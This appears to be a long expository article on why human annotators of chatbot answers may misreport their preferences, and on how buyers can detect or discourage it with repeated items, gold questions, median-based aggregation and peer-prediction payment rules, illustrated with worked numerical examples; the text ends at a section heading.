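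A chatbot's answer, like a bottle of wine and unlike a freelancer, can't put pressure on the person rating it, so any drift in annotators' scores may also be slow. Even slow drift could mislead a buyer who compares scores from different dates. Suppose annotators gave last year's model an average of 3.7 and give this year's model 3.9. If they now score answers of the same quality 0.2 points higher, the new model is no better. The buyer can avoid this by having the same annotators score both models' answers in the same session.

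Inflation does more damage near the top of the scale. If an annotator raises every score by one point on a five-point scale, a 3 and a 4 become a 4 and a 5, which preserves the difference, but a 4 and a 5 both become 5s. If the buyer converts scores into comparisons, the second pair becomes a tie. The reward model then can't learn which answer she preferred, and no later correction can recover the difference. This matters more as models improve, because more of their answers deserve high scores.

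The rating form can add to the pressure if it requires a comment only for low scores. Each low score then takes longer, and an annotator with a time limit has a reason to round up. Filippas and colleagues describe related evidence from hotels, which received fewer but longer negative reviews once they started replying to reviews. One explanation is that dissatisfied guests no longer wanted to post short complaints they might have to defend. Asking for a comment on every score, or on a random sample, would at least make high and low scores take equal effort.

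### When annotators review colleagues or have to agree

Retaliation and reluctance to harm also affect how a reviewer judges a colleague's comparison. She may work with him next week, he may review her work, and he could lose future work if she rejects the comparison. In the marketplace model, she would feel a larger fraction of his loss than of a stranger's, so she would have to value honesty more to reject his comparison.

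Suppose the colleague chose the pasta answer with the mistake about salt, and the reviewer notices but passes his work. Her approval is strategic, even though his label may have been sincere. The vendor's records then show that two people checked the item. The damage is limited if she rejects most bad labels and lets a few through for friends. But if reviewers come to see any rejection as an accusation, reviews will catch few bad labels, and a pass rate close to 100% will look like excellent work.

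There is also some direct testimony about pressure among people who rate chatbot answers. On 11 September 2025, the Guardian reported that when two of Google's contract raters at GlobalLogic disagreed, they had to meet to reach a consensus. One worker said the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or motivation can sway a group's decision. One worker's account can't show how common bullying was, but it describes pressure that the marketplace studies would miss. This pressure comes from the other rater and would exist even if nobody's pay depended on agreement.

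Meetings can also improve labels. If one rater points out the mistake about salt and the other changes her mind, her new label is sincere and better than the old one. The new label is strategic if she gives in because he won't stop arguing and she has other tasks to finish.

The effect of pressure between paired raters depends on who wins their disagreements. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and the vendor pairs them at random. Both raters will prefer A in 49% of pairs and B in 9%, and they will disagree in the other 42%. If the more forceful rater wins and forcefulness is unrelated to taste, half of the disagreements go each way, so 70% of the final labels still favor A and the reward model's scores don't change. But if the rater who prefers B always backs down because she knows most people prefer A, the share for A rises to 91%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead grows from 0.85 points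 to 2.31.

The vendor sees complete agreement whether raters were persuaded in their meetings or just gave in. It could tell which happened by saving each rater's answer before they talk and asking again in private afterwards. A rater who was persuaded should keep her new answer, while one who gave in has no reason to.

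## Annotators who want to steer the trained model

An annotator may care how a chatbot behaves for reasons unrelated to pay. For example, if she thinks chatbots hedge too much, she may pick a blunt answer over one she thinks is better, hoping to make the next model blunter.

Exaggeration is easiest to see with scores. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) gives the example of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the overall rating towards her real opinion. If nine other people's ratings average 4 and she thinks the response deserves a 6, an honest rating brings the average to 4.2, while a 10 brings it to 4.6, closer to the 6 she wants.

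An annotator can exaggerate a preference over many choices between A and B, though not in a single one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone who scores blunt answers half a point above hedged ones will choose the blunt one about 62% of the time. If she chooses it 95% of the time, her labels look like those of someone who scores blunt answers three points higher. She can also help her favourite answer by lying about a different pair.

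### Reward learning as an election

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to each of the other candidates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward learning ranks answers by Borda count when annotators have different preferences. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

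Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to a medical question. A is brief, B is detailed and C is a refusal. Sixty annotators prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 prefer B to A and A to C. Now suppose those 40 pretend to prefer C to A.

| Answer | Average win rate if all are sincere | Average win rate if the 40 misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 80% | 60% |
| B (detailed) | 70% | 70% |
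| C (refusal) | 0% | 20% |

The detailed answer (B) now wins, although nobody lied when comparing it with the brief one (A). Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the misreported labels puts B about 0.3 points above A, even though 60% of the direct comparisons between them still favour A. Only 21 of the 40 need to lie for B to win, and five would be enough if the split were 52 to 48 instead of 60 to 40.

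If the 60 retaliate by ranking the refusal above B, A wins again, but the refusal comes second. The reward model scores the refusal above B, a detailed answer that all 100 annotators think is better.

The way some companies prepare their data would protect them from this particular trick. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair. The brief answer then wins both of its comparisons by 60 to 40, whatever the minority claims about the refusal.

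People who misreport this way may have a good reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, trained on feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The grant matters a great deal to the few who need it, but a comparison doesn't record how strongly the person prefers one answer. A student who wants the chatbot to keep mentioning the grant may feel that lying about other answers is the only way to make her view count.

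### Do people vote this way?

Siththaranjan and colleagues argue from voting theory that annotators have a reason to misreport, but they did not observe any doing so. Green-Armytage (2013) simulated eight voting rules in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* and found the Borda count among the most vulnerable to strategic voting.

People don't always misreport their preferences when they could gain by it. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran Borda elections with 144 participants, nearly all undergraduates. Committees of three chose among four options, and each member's pay depended on which option won. One member of each committee knew the other two members' preferences and could hope to gain about €1.50 by voting insincerely.

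75% of the members who knew only their own preferences voted sincerely, compared with 31% of those who knew everyone's. Some informed members also saw how the other two had voted, which removed the risk of lying. Only about half of these members lied when it would get them a better result.

Insincere voters may also fail to get what they want. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared three voting rules in the laboratory and found that the Borda count produced the fewest sincere votes but also the fewest votes that were the voter's best response. Annotators who try to steer a model could therefore distort it without moving it the way they intended.

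Annotators usually know much less than any of these voters. They rarely see one another's labels and may not know how the company will combine them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but most annotators have little chance to learn the rule.

### The price of making honesty pay

A training method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can expect to get a final model she likes better by answering as if she had other preferences, whatever the other labellers do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two recent methods designed for people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

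Their example, with ten labellers, works roughly as follows. Answer A is accurate, which is worth one point to each of nine labellers and nothing to the tenth. Answer B is inaccurate but contains a faint joke, worth 0.01 points to the tenth labeller, and many semicolons, which nobody values. If everyone is honest, the method picks A, which has a total value of nine points. But if the tenth labeller answers as though she valued semicolons very highly, the method can assign B slightly more than nine points and pick it instead, which reduces the true total from 9 to 0.01.

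The damage is so large because the method lets one labeller claim a preference as strong as those of the other nine combined. If the method limited each labeller's claim to one point, A would still win. The example proves that the method doesn't always protect against a labeller who lies, but it doesn't show how much harm a typical liar would do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a limit on every strategyproof method, using a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. The theorem states that if a voting rule can choose any of at least three candidates and nobody can gain by lying, it must always pick one particular voter's favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat answers as candidates and labellers as voters, with each labeller's scores following her ranking. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule,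 so it must either always pick one particular labeller's favourite answer or consider only two answers. A method that uses chance can also choose at random among such rules.

Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth one point to her and nothing to anyone else. A compromise answer is worth 0.99 points to each of them, so its total value is 9.9, while each favourite's is 1. A method that picks one labeller's favourite, even if it draws the labeller at random, never picks the compromise. A method that considers only two answers can do just as badly, because both may be worthless to everyone. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. When labellers mostly agree, picking one labeller's favourite loses little welfare.

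*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary reward learning can have the same effect on people's welfare as answering each question by copying a randomly chosen labeller. If honest labellers would always choose the answer they prefer, ordinary reward learning is strategyproof, because labellers can't exaggerate their preferences and lying about a pair only makes the model more likely to choose the answer they like less. This also requires, among other things, that the model face the same mix of questions in use as in training.

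This result differs from the medical example, where lying about the refusal helped the annotators, because the company uses the scores differently. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the chatbot chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, so the lie would hurt the 40 by producing more refusals. If the company instead trained its chatbot hard towards the highest-scoring answer, the chatbot would give B nearly every time, even though its lead is small, and the 40 would get what they wanted.

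Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested the random-labeller rule on four sets of real choices, including 2,387 people's comparisons of chatbot answers. The rule lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare in these data, so the 1/k limit may be a poor guide to how much welfare a strategyproof rule would lose in practice.

### A median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method under which labellers can gain only a little by lying. It uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate how much weight she gives to features such as brevity, then takes the median weight across labellers for each feature.

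Suppose five labellers give brevity weights of −1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 1.1 and the median is 1. If the labeller with a weight of 3 claims 300 instead, the average rises to 60.5 but the median stays at 1. She could change the median only by claiming a weight below 1, which would make the model less brief.

The estimates are uncertain because each labeller makes a limited number of comparisons. The method therefore calculates a range of plausible weights for each labeller and, from these, a range of possible medians. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable median, which is why Kleine Buening and colleagues call it pessimistic.

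The proof assumes that each labeller's scores are a weighted sum of known features, and that a model can have more or less of any feature without affecting the others. The second assumption is hard to believe for a chatbot, which can't keep shortening its answers without losing detail. Each labeller must also have compared a wide enough variety of answers to reveal her weights. The upper bound on what she can gain by lying then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

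The model is also good for the group only if the median weight is close to the average, which isn't the case with the Pell Grant. If eight students give information about the grant a weight of −0.1 and two give it a weight of 5, the average is 0.92 but the median is −0.1. The median rule protects the group from a student who pretends to need the grant, but it would also drop the information for the two who do need it.

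### Paying with influence or with money

Hao and Duan's scheme gives accurate labellers more influence. Labellers report the probability that one answer is better, and the company takes a weighted average of the reports. It later learns from customers' experience which answer was better, and reduces each labeller's weight in proportion to her squared error.

Suppose a labeller thinks there is a 70% chance that A is better. If she reports 70%, her expected squared error is 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, the error rises to 0.30 and she loses more influence. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is each labeller's best strategy, and that over many rounds the company does nearly as well on average as if it had known from the start whom to trust. They tested the scheme in simulations with randomly generated preferences.

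The scheme assumes that labellers want influence over many rounds, and that somebody eventually finds out the right answer. Hao and Duan's later version for mobile apps, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), uses questions that sensors can settle afterwards, such as whether a road is congested. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Mechanical Turk, have no such check. Sensors also can't settle judgements such as whether an answer was patronising.

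What labellers want also matters. In Hao and Duan's 2024 model, the median rule fails because each labeller wants the company to adopt their own report and so tries to guess where the median will fall. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labellers care about the final model, regardless of who gets the credit.

Other researchers would use money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions designs based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, under which a participant pays for the loss her report causes others. The semicolon enthusiast would have to pay the equivalent of nine points to gain 0.01, so she would tell the truth. This assumes that people can put a monetary value on a model's behaviour and that the company can charge them for changing it. It might suit businesses that share a model, but contractors who expect wages are unlikely to agree to pay. Paying annotators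 according to how their reports compare with other people's is easier to imagine in this setting, though such payments are aimed at people who want money more than influence.

### Could a paid annotator do it?

One annotator on a large project has almost no power to steer the model. If 10,000 annotators each supply the same number of labels and one of them switches all of hers from A to B, A's share falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. She often doesn't know which model she is helping to train, and she may never find out whether her labels had any effect, though a reviewer may reject them the same day.

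An annotator who wants to steer the model has more influence on topics that few annotators are qualified to judge. If she is one of six on a project who can assess answers about Icelandic tax law, she supplies about a sixth of the labels on that subject, and the reward model may have little other data on it to learn from.

Groups are a more realistic worry, because people with the same interest can push in the same direction without planning it. Workers who do want to coordinate already have forums where they swap advice about tasks. Lawyers hired to compare legal answers, for example, might all favour the one that tells the user to hire a lawyer. But many lawyers sincerely believe that people should consult a lawyer, and their labels would look the same as those of lawyers trying to steer the model.

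None of these theoretical papers documents a real case of a paid annotator misreporting preferences to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues write only that labellers "might" amplify biases that suit their views. Hao and Duan cite Mechanical Turk workers who gave false answers to screening questions, but those workers wanted access to better-paid tasks. Hao and Duan also cite weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, supposedly to gain influence over the final forecast. A simpler explanation is that people complain more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine.

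## Checking annotators with experts, gold questions and repeated items

A buyer can look for bad labels by checking a sample of an annotator's work, whatever the annotator's motive. If the question is factual, the buyer can look up the answer, but preferences are much harder to check. Liu and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer, a public preference dataset, in which a user asks "What is the history of the bed?" Both answers go from simple platforms through canopy beds to modern mattresses, so the buyer can learn little from either choice about how closely the annotator read.

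The finished model can't be used to check an annotator's work either. Its training data mix her labels with many other people's, and often with AI-generated ones, so nobody can trace a good or bad result back to her.

### A model of attention

Liu and colleagues describe each annotator by a single number, η (eta), the probability that she attends to a comparison. When she attends, she reports a real preference, and when she doesn't, she flips a coin. If an expert labels the same comparisons, the two of them agree with probability:

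P(agree) = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how clear the preferences are and how far the annotator and the expert share them. For a single comparison it equals 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that an attentive annotator prefers the first answer and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are certain to prefer the same answer, c is 1. If each has a 70% chance of preferring the first answer, c is only 0.16, and they agree 58% of the time even if the annotator reads every word. For a whole dataset, c is the average over all comparisons.

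The table compares an annotator who attends to 80% of comparisons with one who attends to all of them. The last column gives roughly how many labels an expert must check to tell the two apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Preferences | Agreement if η = 0.8 | Agreement if η = 1 | Checked labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and shared (c = 0.9) | 86% | 95% | 110 |
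| Unclear or not shared (c = 0.2) | 58% | 60% | 6,500 |

Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels per annotator a buyer would need to check in four preference datasets. The estimate was 100 to 500 for three of them and far fewer for the fourth, where most comparisons have a clear winner. These are best-case figures because they assume a test that uses the exact share of people who prefer each answer. The researchers inferred those shares from reward models and quality scores, and in one dataset the scores came from GPT-4, so real people may disagree more or less than the estimates assume.

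An annotator might label 1,000 comparisons a week, and an expert would have to relabel several hundred of them to check the work. A buyer who can afford that could hire the expert to do the labelling instead, but would still need a way to check the expert.

Attention can even lower an annotator's score. Suppose she has a 70% chance of preferring the shorter answer and the expert has a 70% chance of preferring the longer one. Then c is −0.16, and she agrees with the expert 42% of the time if she reads everything and 50% if she chooses at random. Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that an annotator and an expert would disagree on most of a dataset, but they could on a narrower topic, such as how much a chatbot should hedge.

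### Paying for agreement with the expert

In the model, an annotator can raise her agreement with the expert only by paying attention, but a real annotator can also learn the expert's habits. Suppose c is 0.2 and the expert picks the longer answer in 80% of comparisons. An annotator who reads everything and reports her own preference agrees with the expert 60% of the time. If she instead always clicks the longer answer, which doesn't require reading anything, she agrees 80% of the time, so a bonus for agreement pays her more.

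Agreement of 80% should make this buyer suspicious, because with c at 0.2 the formula gives an η of 3, and even an annotator who attends to every comparison has an η of only 1. But buyers rarely know c precisely, and an annotator who happens to share the expert's tastes would also score above 60%. In practice, the buyer would probably give both annotators the bonus. Rotating the experts would make learning one person's quirks less useful, but annotators would still benefit from copying any preference that all the experts share.

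### Showing the same comparison twice

Liu and colleagues propose comparing each annotator with herself. The buyer shows her some comparisons a second time and counts how often she gives the same label:

P(same label) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

An attentive annotator changes her answer to a repeated item with probability δ/2. The researchers set δ to 0.02 in their main simulations, so an annotator who attends to every comparison repeats her label 99% of the time, and one who attends to 80% of comparisons repeats it 89% of the time. About 60 repeated items are enough to tell the two apart with the same 5% error rates as before. An annotator with unusual tastes passes as easily as anyone else, so this check is much fairer to minority opinions than comparison with an expert.

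But a δ of 0.02 means that attentive people change their minds only once in 100 comparisons. That looks optimistic given how unsteady the ratings in PRISM were, although a score out of 100 changes more easily than a choice between two answers. With δ at 0.2, which Liu and colleagues also tried, the two annotators repeat their labels 90% and 82% of the time, and the buyer needs about 200 repeated items, still far fewer than 6,500.

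Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the overall result. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is an improvement if the removed annotators had no opinion to report, but the buyer loses some sincere labels if they had considered views that varied from day to day.

Some studies compare annotators' ratings both with other people's ratings and with their own earlier ones. In *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022), workers on Mechanical Turk rated the quality of video-call recordings. The first half of each session included five "golden" videos, which other people had rated in a pilot study to provide reference ratings, and the second half repeated five videos the worker had already rated. A worker who clicks at random should fail both checks, but one with unusual but steady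 tastes could fail on the golden videos and pass on the repeated ones. A buyer who runs both checks therefore has some chance of telling these workers apart.

### An annotator who follows a fixed rule

An annotator who always picks the longer answer, without reading either, gives the same label both times a pair is shown. Her consistency is 100%, higher than the 99% of someone who reads everything. With δ at 0.02, the formula gives her an η of 1.02, which Liu and colleagues cap at 1, so she counts as fully attentive.

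The coin-flip model leaves her out because it assumes that people who save effort answer at random. The later sections of the paper don't address this objection. Liu and colleagues write that their annotators "randomly misreport" labels, in contrast to the deliberate misreporting that Hao and Duan study. In an appendix, they remark that poor work is easier to detect if it follows a more predictable "fixed pattern". They are referring to tests that compare an annotator's labels with the whole population's preferences. A self-consistency check only compares her label with her own earlier one, so a fixed pattern helps her pass.

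The buyer can catch an annotator who always clicks the answer on the left by swapping the two answers when the item is repeated, but this won't catch one who always clicks the longer answer. An annotator who lets a chatbot choose will probably also give mostly the same choices both times, as will a strategic annotator who reads both answers carefully and then clicks the one her reviewer would like.

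Counting how often an annotator picks the longer answer helps catch one who always does, since hardly anyone sincerely prefers the longer answer in 1,000 comparisons out of 1,000. An annotator who follows this rule only when one answer is obviously longer is much harder to identify, because someone who likes detail might make the same choices. Repeated items also fail to catch annotators who consistently misread the question. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing how different groups answer the same items and asking annotators how they understand the criteria. Asking works for honest misunderstandings, but a strategic annotator has no reason to describe her rule.

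### Turning the checks into pay

Liu and colleagues next ask how much a buyer loses by basing pay on a sample of checked items. Ideally, the buyer would observe η directly and pay a fixed wage for the level of attention it wants. In practice, pay depends on n checked items and therefore partly on luck. An annotator who dislikes risk will accept such a contract only if it pays more on average, and this extra pay accounts for most of the buyer's loss.

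They compare two simple contracts:

Threshold bonus: pay = w + bonus, if at least k of the n items pass (otherwise w)

Linear pay: pay = a + b × (share of items that pass)

An item passes if the annotator's label matches the expert's or, in a self-consistency check, her own earlier label. As n grows, the buyer's shortfall shrinks at these rates:

Threshold bonus: order 1/√(I n log n)

Linear pay: order 1/(I n)

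The term I is the information that one checked item gives about η. It equals c²/(1 − c²η²), with 1 − δ in place of c for repeated items. Checking 400 items instead of 100 reduces the shortfall to about 44% of its previous size with a threshold bonus and to 25% with linear pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the linear rate.

The threshold bonus does worse because the annotator adjusts her effort to it. When the buyer checks more items, luck matters less, so the annotator can aim closer to the threshold. She reduces her effort until the saving is no longer worth the added risk of missing the bonus. In one simulation, the best contract paid a bonus to annotators who repeated their labels on at least 85 of 100 items. The annotator's best response was an η of about 0.82, which makes her consistent about 90% of the time and leaves her a margin of roughly five items.

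Both contracts become expensive when preferences are unclear. At an η of 0.9, an expert-checked item gives nearly 60 times as much information when c is 0.9 as when c is 0.2. With linear pay, the buyer would therefore need nearly 60 times as many checked items when c is 0.2 to get equally close to the ideal.

If the annotator doesn't mind risk, linear pay reaches the ideal however few items the buyer checks. But b must then be 2/c times the cost to her of a little more attention, which is about 2.2 times that cost when c is 0.9 and 10 times when c is 0.2. A few questions like the one about beds could change her income a lot, and people who live on this work probably mind that risk.

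A buyer may still prefer a threshold. In a second paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, the same four researchers and Zhongze Cai point out that a threshold lets the buyer set a definite standard, while linear pay gives the buyer less control over how much effort the annotator chooses (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

All these results assume that the annotator chooses only how attentive to be. If she can also follow a fixed rule, linear pay for consistency encourages her to do so instead of reading the answers. Suppose b is $100 a month. An annotator who attends to everything passes 99% of the repeated items and earns a + $99 on average. One who always clicks the longer answer earns a + $100 without reading either answer. Raising b would increase her advantage.

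### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions can catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer, if the buyer chooses the questions well. If the shorter answer is correct in ten of 20 gold questions, this annotator scores 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

Liu, Cai and colleagues say a gold question should have a certain answer, so that people aren't penalised for merely disagreeing with the buyer. It should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't recognise the test and save their effort for it. The researchers recommend using a few tens of gold questions, or up to about a hundred.

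To find suitable items cheaply, the researchers run an existing reward model over the unlabelled comparisons and keep those where its predicted probability is furthest from 50%. They tested the method on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time among the 10% of comparisons where its predictions were most certain. Two other reward models gave similar results.

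These tests show that the reward model's confident choices usually match the recorded labels, but the labels may share its biases. If earlier annotators favoured long answers to please their reviewers, a reward model trained on their labels could favour the longer answer about pasta with high confidence, and careful annotators would fail a gold question based on that choice. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts screen the candidates, which should remove many such items if the experts check the facts.

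They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator saw nine pairs of answers, mostly to requests for help with something harmful or illegal, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the tests were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two tests with an added sentence that told them which answer to select for the bonus. The researchers then compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven pairs, where the safer answer was also fairly clear.

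| Type of test | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Question with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better. But the difference between the two gaps is about four points, less than a third of one question out of seven, so it could be chance with groups this small. The instructions may also have confused people who were paying attention. One was to select an answer that explained how to use social media to make an ex feel bad, although the task was to choose the safer answer. Someone who took the instruction for part of the user's message would have correctly chosen the safer answer and failed the check.

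Both groups had tests and a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether gold questions made anyone work harder. It also can't show whether the questions made anyone more honest, because the annotators had little reason to hide which answer they thought was safer.

Gold questions with clear answers don't in themselves distort ratings on matters of taste, because an annotator can pass them all and still report unpopular preferences on everything else. But she doesn't know which items are tests, so she may give the answer she thinks is safest on all of them. A buyer could make this less likely by promising to test only questions with clear answers, as long as annotators believe the promise. Such tests won't detect an annotator who answers every clear question correctly but gives her reviewer's favourite answer on matters of taste.

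### When annotators recognise the tests

Annotators can easily find gold questions if a buyer reuses the same few. Suppose three annotators see each ordinary comparison, but everyone on the project sees the gold questions. If four annotators compare notes on a forum and find that they have all seen the same item, they know it is a test. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers who identify gold questions together can give them extra attention, which makes the questions useless as checks.

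Careless annotators look attentive when they can recognise the tests. Suppose an annotator recognises 90% of the tests and answers those correctly, but flips a coin on the remaining tests and on every ordinary comparison. She passes 95% of the tests, and the buyer wrongly concludes that she attends to 90% of her work.

The buyer can use a larger pool of gold questions and retire each one after a few uses. This is expensive if experts write them, which is a good reason to use a reward model to find candidates. Annotators can't share information about repeated comparisons as easily, because each annotator can have her own set. But she may recognise a comparison from earlier in the day and give the answer she remembers. If she often does this, the check measures her memory as much as her attention.

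Some buyers tell annotators which items are tests and use those items for training. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) tested this on Mechanical Turk, where workers drew boxes around all the faces in a photograph. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. Extra pay for crowded photographs, bonuses after the task, and two ways of dividing up the work all failed to improve quality. Quality improved when gold questions showed workers their accuracy as they went along. The best version tested workers at the start and throughout, with warnings and bonuses that depended on their results, and raised accuracy by about 7% compared with having no such questions.

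Annotators who compare chatbot answers could learn a lot from this kind of feedback on factual mistakes. Someone who had missed the error about salt would know to look for similar ones. On questions of taste, the same feedback shows her which answers the buyer likes. Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite evidence that the particular examples used in training can bias workers. If the longer answer wins in most of a buyer's examples, annotators may learn to choose long answers, whether they come to believe these are better or only safer to choose.

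## Payments designed to make truthful answers pay

Gold questions and expert checks need someone who already has an answer to compare with the annotator's. For about two decades, economists and computer scientists have been designing payment rules that don't need such a person. An annotator's pay depends on how her answer relates to other people's, and the designers choose the formula so that she expects to earn most by reporting what she thinks. A rule with this property is *incentive-compatible*, provided the assumptions behind the proof hold. Most of this research consists of theorems about people who care only about money and calculate perfectly, and real people have sometimes behaved quite differently.

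### Paying for an honest forecast

The formulas go back to a simpler problem, in which the truth eventually comes out. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of good weather tomorrow. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that pays her most on average if she reports the probability she believes. Faltings, in *Using Incentives to Obtain Truthful Information*, gives this example:

pay = 1 + 2 × (the probability she gave to what happened) − (the sum of her squared probabilities)

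If she reports 80% for good weather and 20% for bad, she earns 1.92 when the weather is good and 0.72 when it is bad, an average of 1.68. Hedging at 50% would earn her 1.50 either way. Claiming to be certain of good weather would earn her 2 or nothing, an average of 1.60. Hao and Duan's scheme, which reduces labellers' influence according to their squared error, relies on the same arithmetic.

Another proper scoring rule pays the annotator the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. This payment is always negative or zero, but the buyer can add a fixed sum to every payment without changing which report pays best.

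Preferences have no equivalent of tomorrow's weather, so a buyer without an expert can only compare a label with other labels.

### Agreement pay and unpopular preferences

The obvious scheme, a bonus for agreeing with another annotator, can pay more for hiding an unpopular preference than for reporting it. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two answers 80% of the time, but one annotator prefers the shorter answer in a particular pair. Her preference is some evidence that this short answer is unusually good, so she puts the chance that a peer chose it at 35% rather than 20%. If matching a random peer pays $1, she expects 35 cents for an honest label and 65 cents for a false one.

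The buyer can fix this by dividing the reward by how often annotators usually give that answer. A match on the shorter answer then pays $5 and a match on the longer one $1.25, so her expected pay is:

Honest label (shorter): 0.35 / 0.20 = $1.75

False label (longer): 0.65 / 0.80 = $0.81

An annotator who prefers the longer answer also expects to earn more by saying so. If all the annotators started with the same expectations, she should think there is about an 84% chance that a peer agrees with her. She would then expect to earn about $1.05 for an honest label and about 81 cents for a false one.

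Faltings suggests the same correction for a game in which two people earn points by describing an image with the same keyword. Players tend to pick very common words, and a larger reward for matching on a rare word would give them a reason to be more specific.

This is the idea behind the *peer truth serum*. It works if annotators who prefer the shorter answer estimate a higher chance that a peer prefers it than annotators who prefer the longer answer do. Paying annotators simply for agreeing works only if every annotator expects most of her peers to share her view, which is a much stronger condition. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) drops earlier rules' assumption that people hold the same beliefs after seeing an item. It requires only that annotators start with the same beliefs and then revise them far enough in the direction of what they saw.

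Even this payment scheme can reward a false report. Faltings describes a plumber with 90% good ratings. A customer watches him work and realises he is incompetent, although by luck he does her job well. She thinks the next customer has a 50% chance of bad service. She would expect to earn 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for reporting good service and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for reporting bad service. She will therefore report a bad experience she didn't have. Faltings calls such a report helpful because it moves the plumber's published rating towards what she believes, but in a preference dataset it would be a false label.

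The correction helps the annotator who prefers the shorter answer only if the buyer tracks how often longer and shorter answers win. Preference datasets record whether the annotator chose the first or the second answer. If the buyer shuffles the order, each position wins about half the time, and dividing by that rate, 0.5, pays her 70 cents for honesty and $1.30 for lying.

### Treating a report as a forecast

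Miller and colleagues solved the problem differently, with a method they called peer prediction. Researchers now use that name for all rules that score people's reports against each other. In their method, a rater says only whether her own experience was good or bad. The buyer works out what someone with that experience should expect the next rater to report, then uses a proper scoring rule to pay her as if she had made that forecast herself.

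In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. People have a good experience with a high-quality product 85% of the time and with a low-quality one 45% of the time. As mentioned earlier, a rater with a bad experience then puts the chance of a good report from the next rater at 54%. After a good experience, she puts it at 71%. With the logarithmic rule and $1.25 added to every payment, the amounts are:

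| Her report | Pay if the next rater reports good | Pay if the next rater reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 91 cents | 1 cent |
| Bad | 63 cents | 47 cents |

A rater who has a bad experience expects to earn 56 cents if she reports it truthfully and 50 cents if she lies. A rater who has a good experience expects 65 cents if she reports it truthfully and 58 cents if she lies. A rater who reports a bad experience earns more when the next rater disagrees with her, because the buyer treats her report as a forecast that the next rater is slightly more likely to have a good experience than a bad one.

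The buyer can scale up all the payments to outweigh a rater's other reasons to lie, such as a bribe from a seller. Here, honesty gains the rater only about six cents. In the earlier model of rejection, an annotator gained $1.00 by giving the answer her reviewer liked. To cancel that gain, the buyer would have to raise these payments roughly 15-fold, and could then owe about $14 for a single rating.

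To calculate the payments, the buyer has to know how common good products are and how reliably people's experiences reflect quality. Raters have to believe the same figures, or at least trust the buyer's calculation. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these figures from past ratings. The assumption of shared starting beliefs remains a difficulty for newer methods too. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to the evaluation and training of language models, calls it the biggest barrier to using the method in practice.

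Honesty is also only one of the possible outcomes. In this example, if all raters always report a good experience, each earns 91 cents, while honest raters average about 62 cents. A rater who reported a bad experience when the others reported a good one would earn 63 cents. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which reports are unrelated to what raters think, but no rater can earn more by changing her report alone. Faltings notes that a buyer who scores each rater against at least three others can make honesty the best-paying equilibrium, or even the only one, but this requires detailed knowledge of what raters believe.

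### Asking people to predict the crowd

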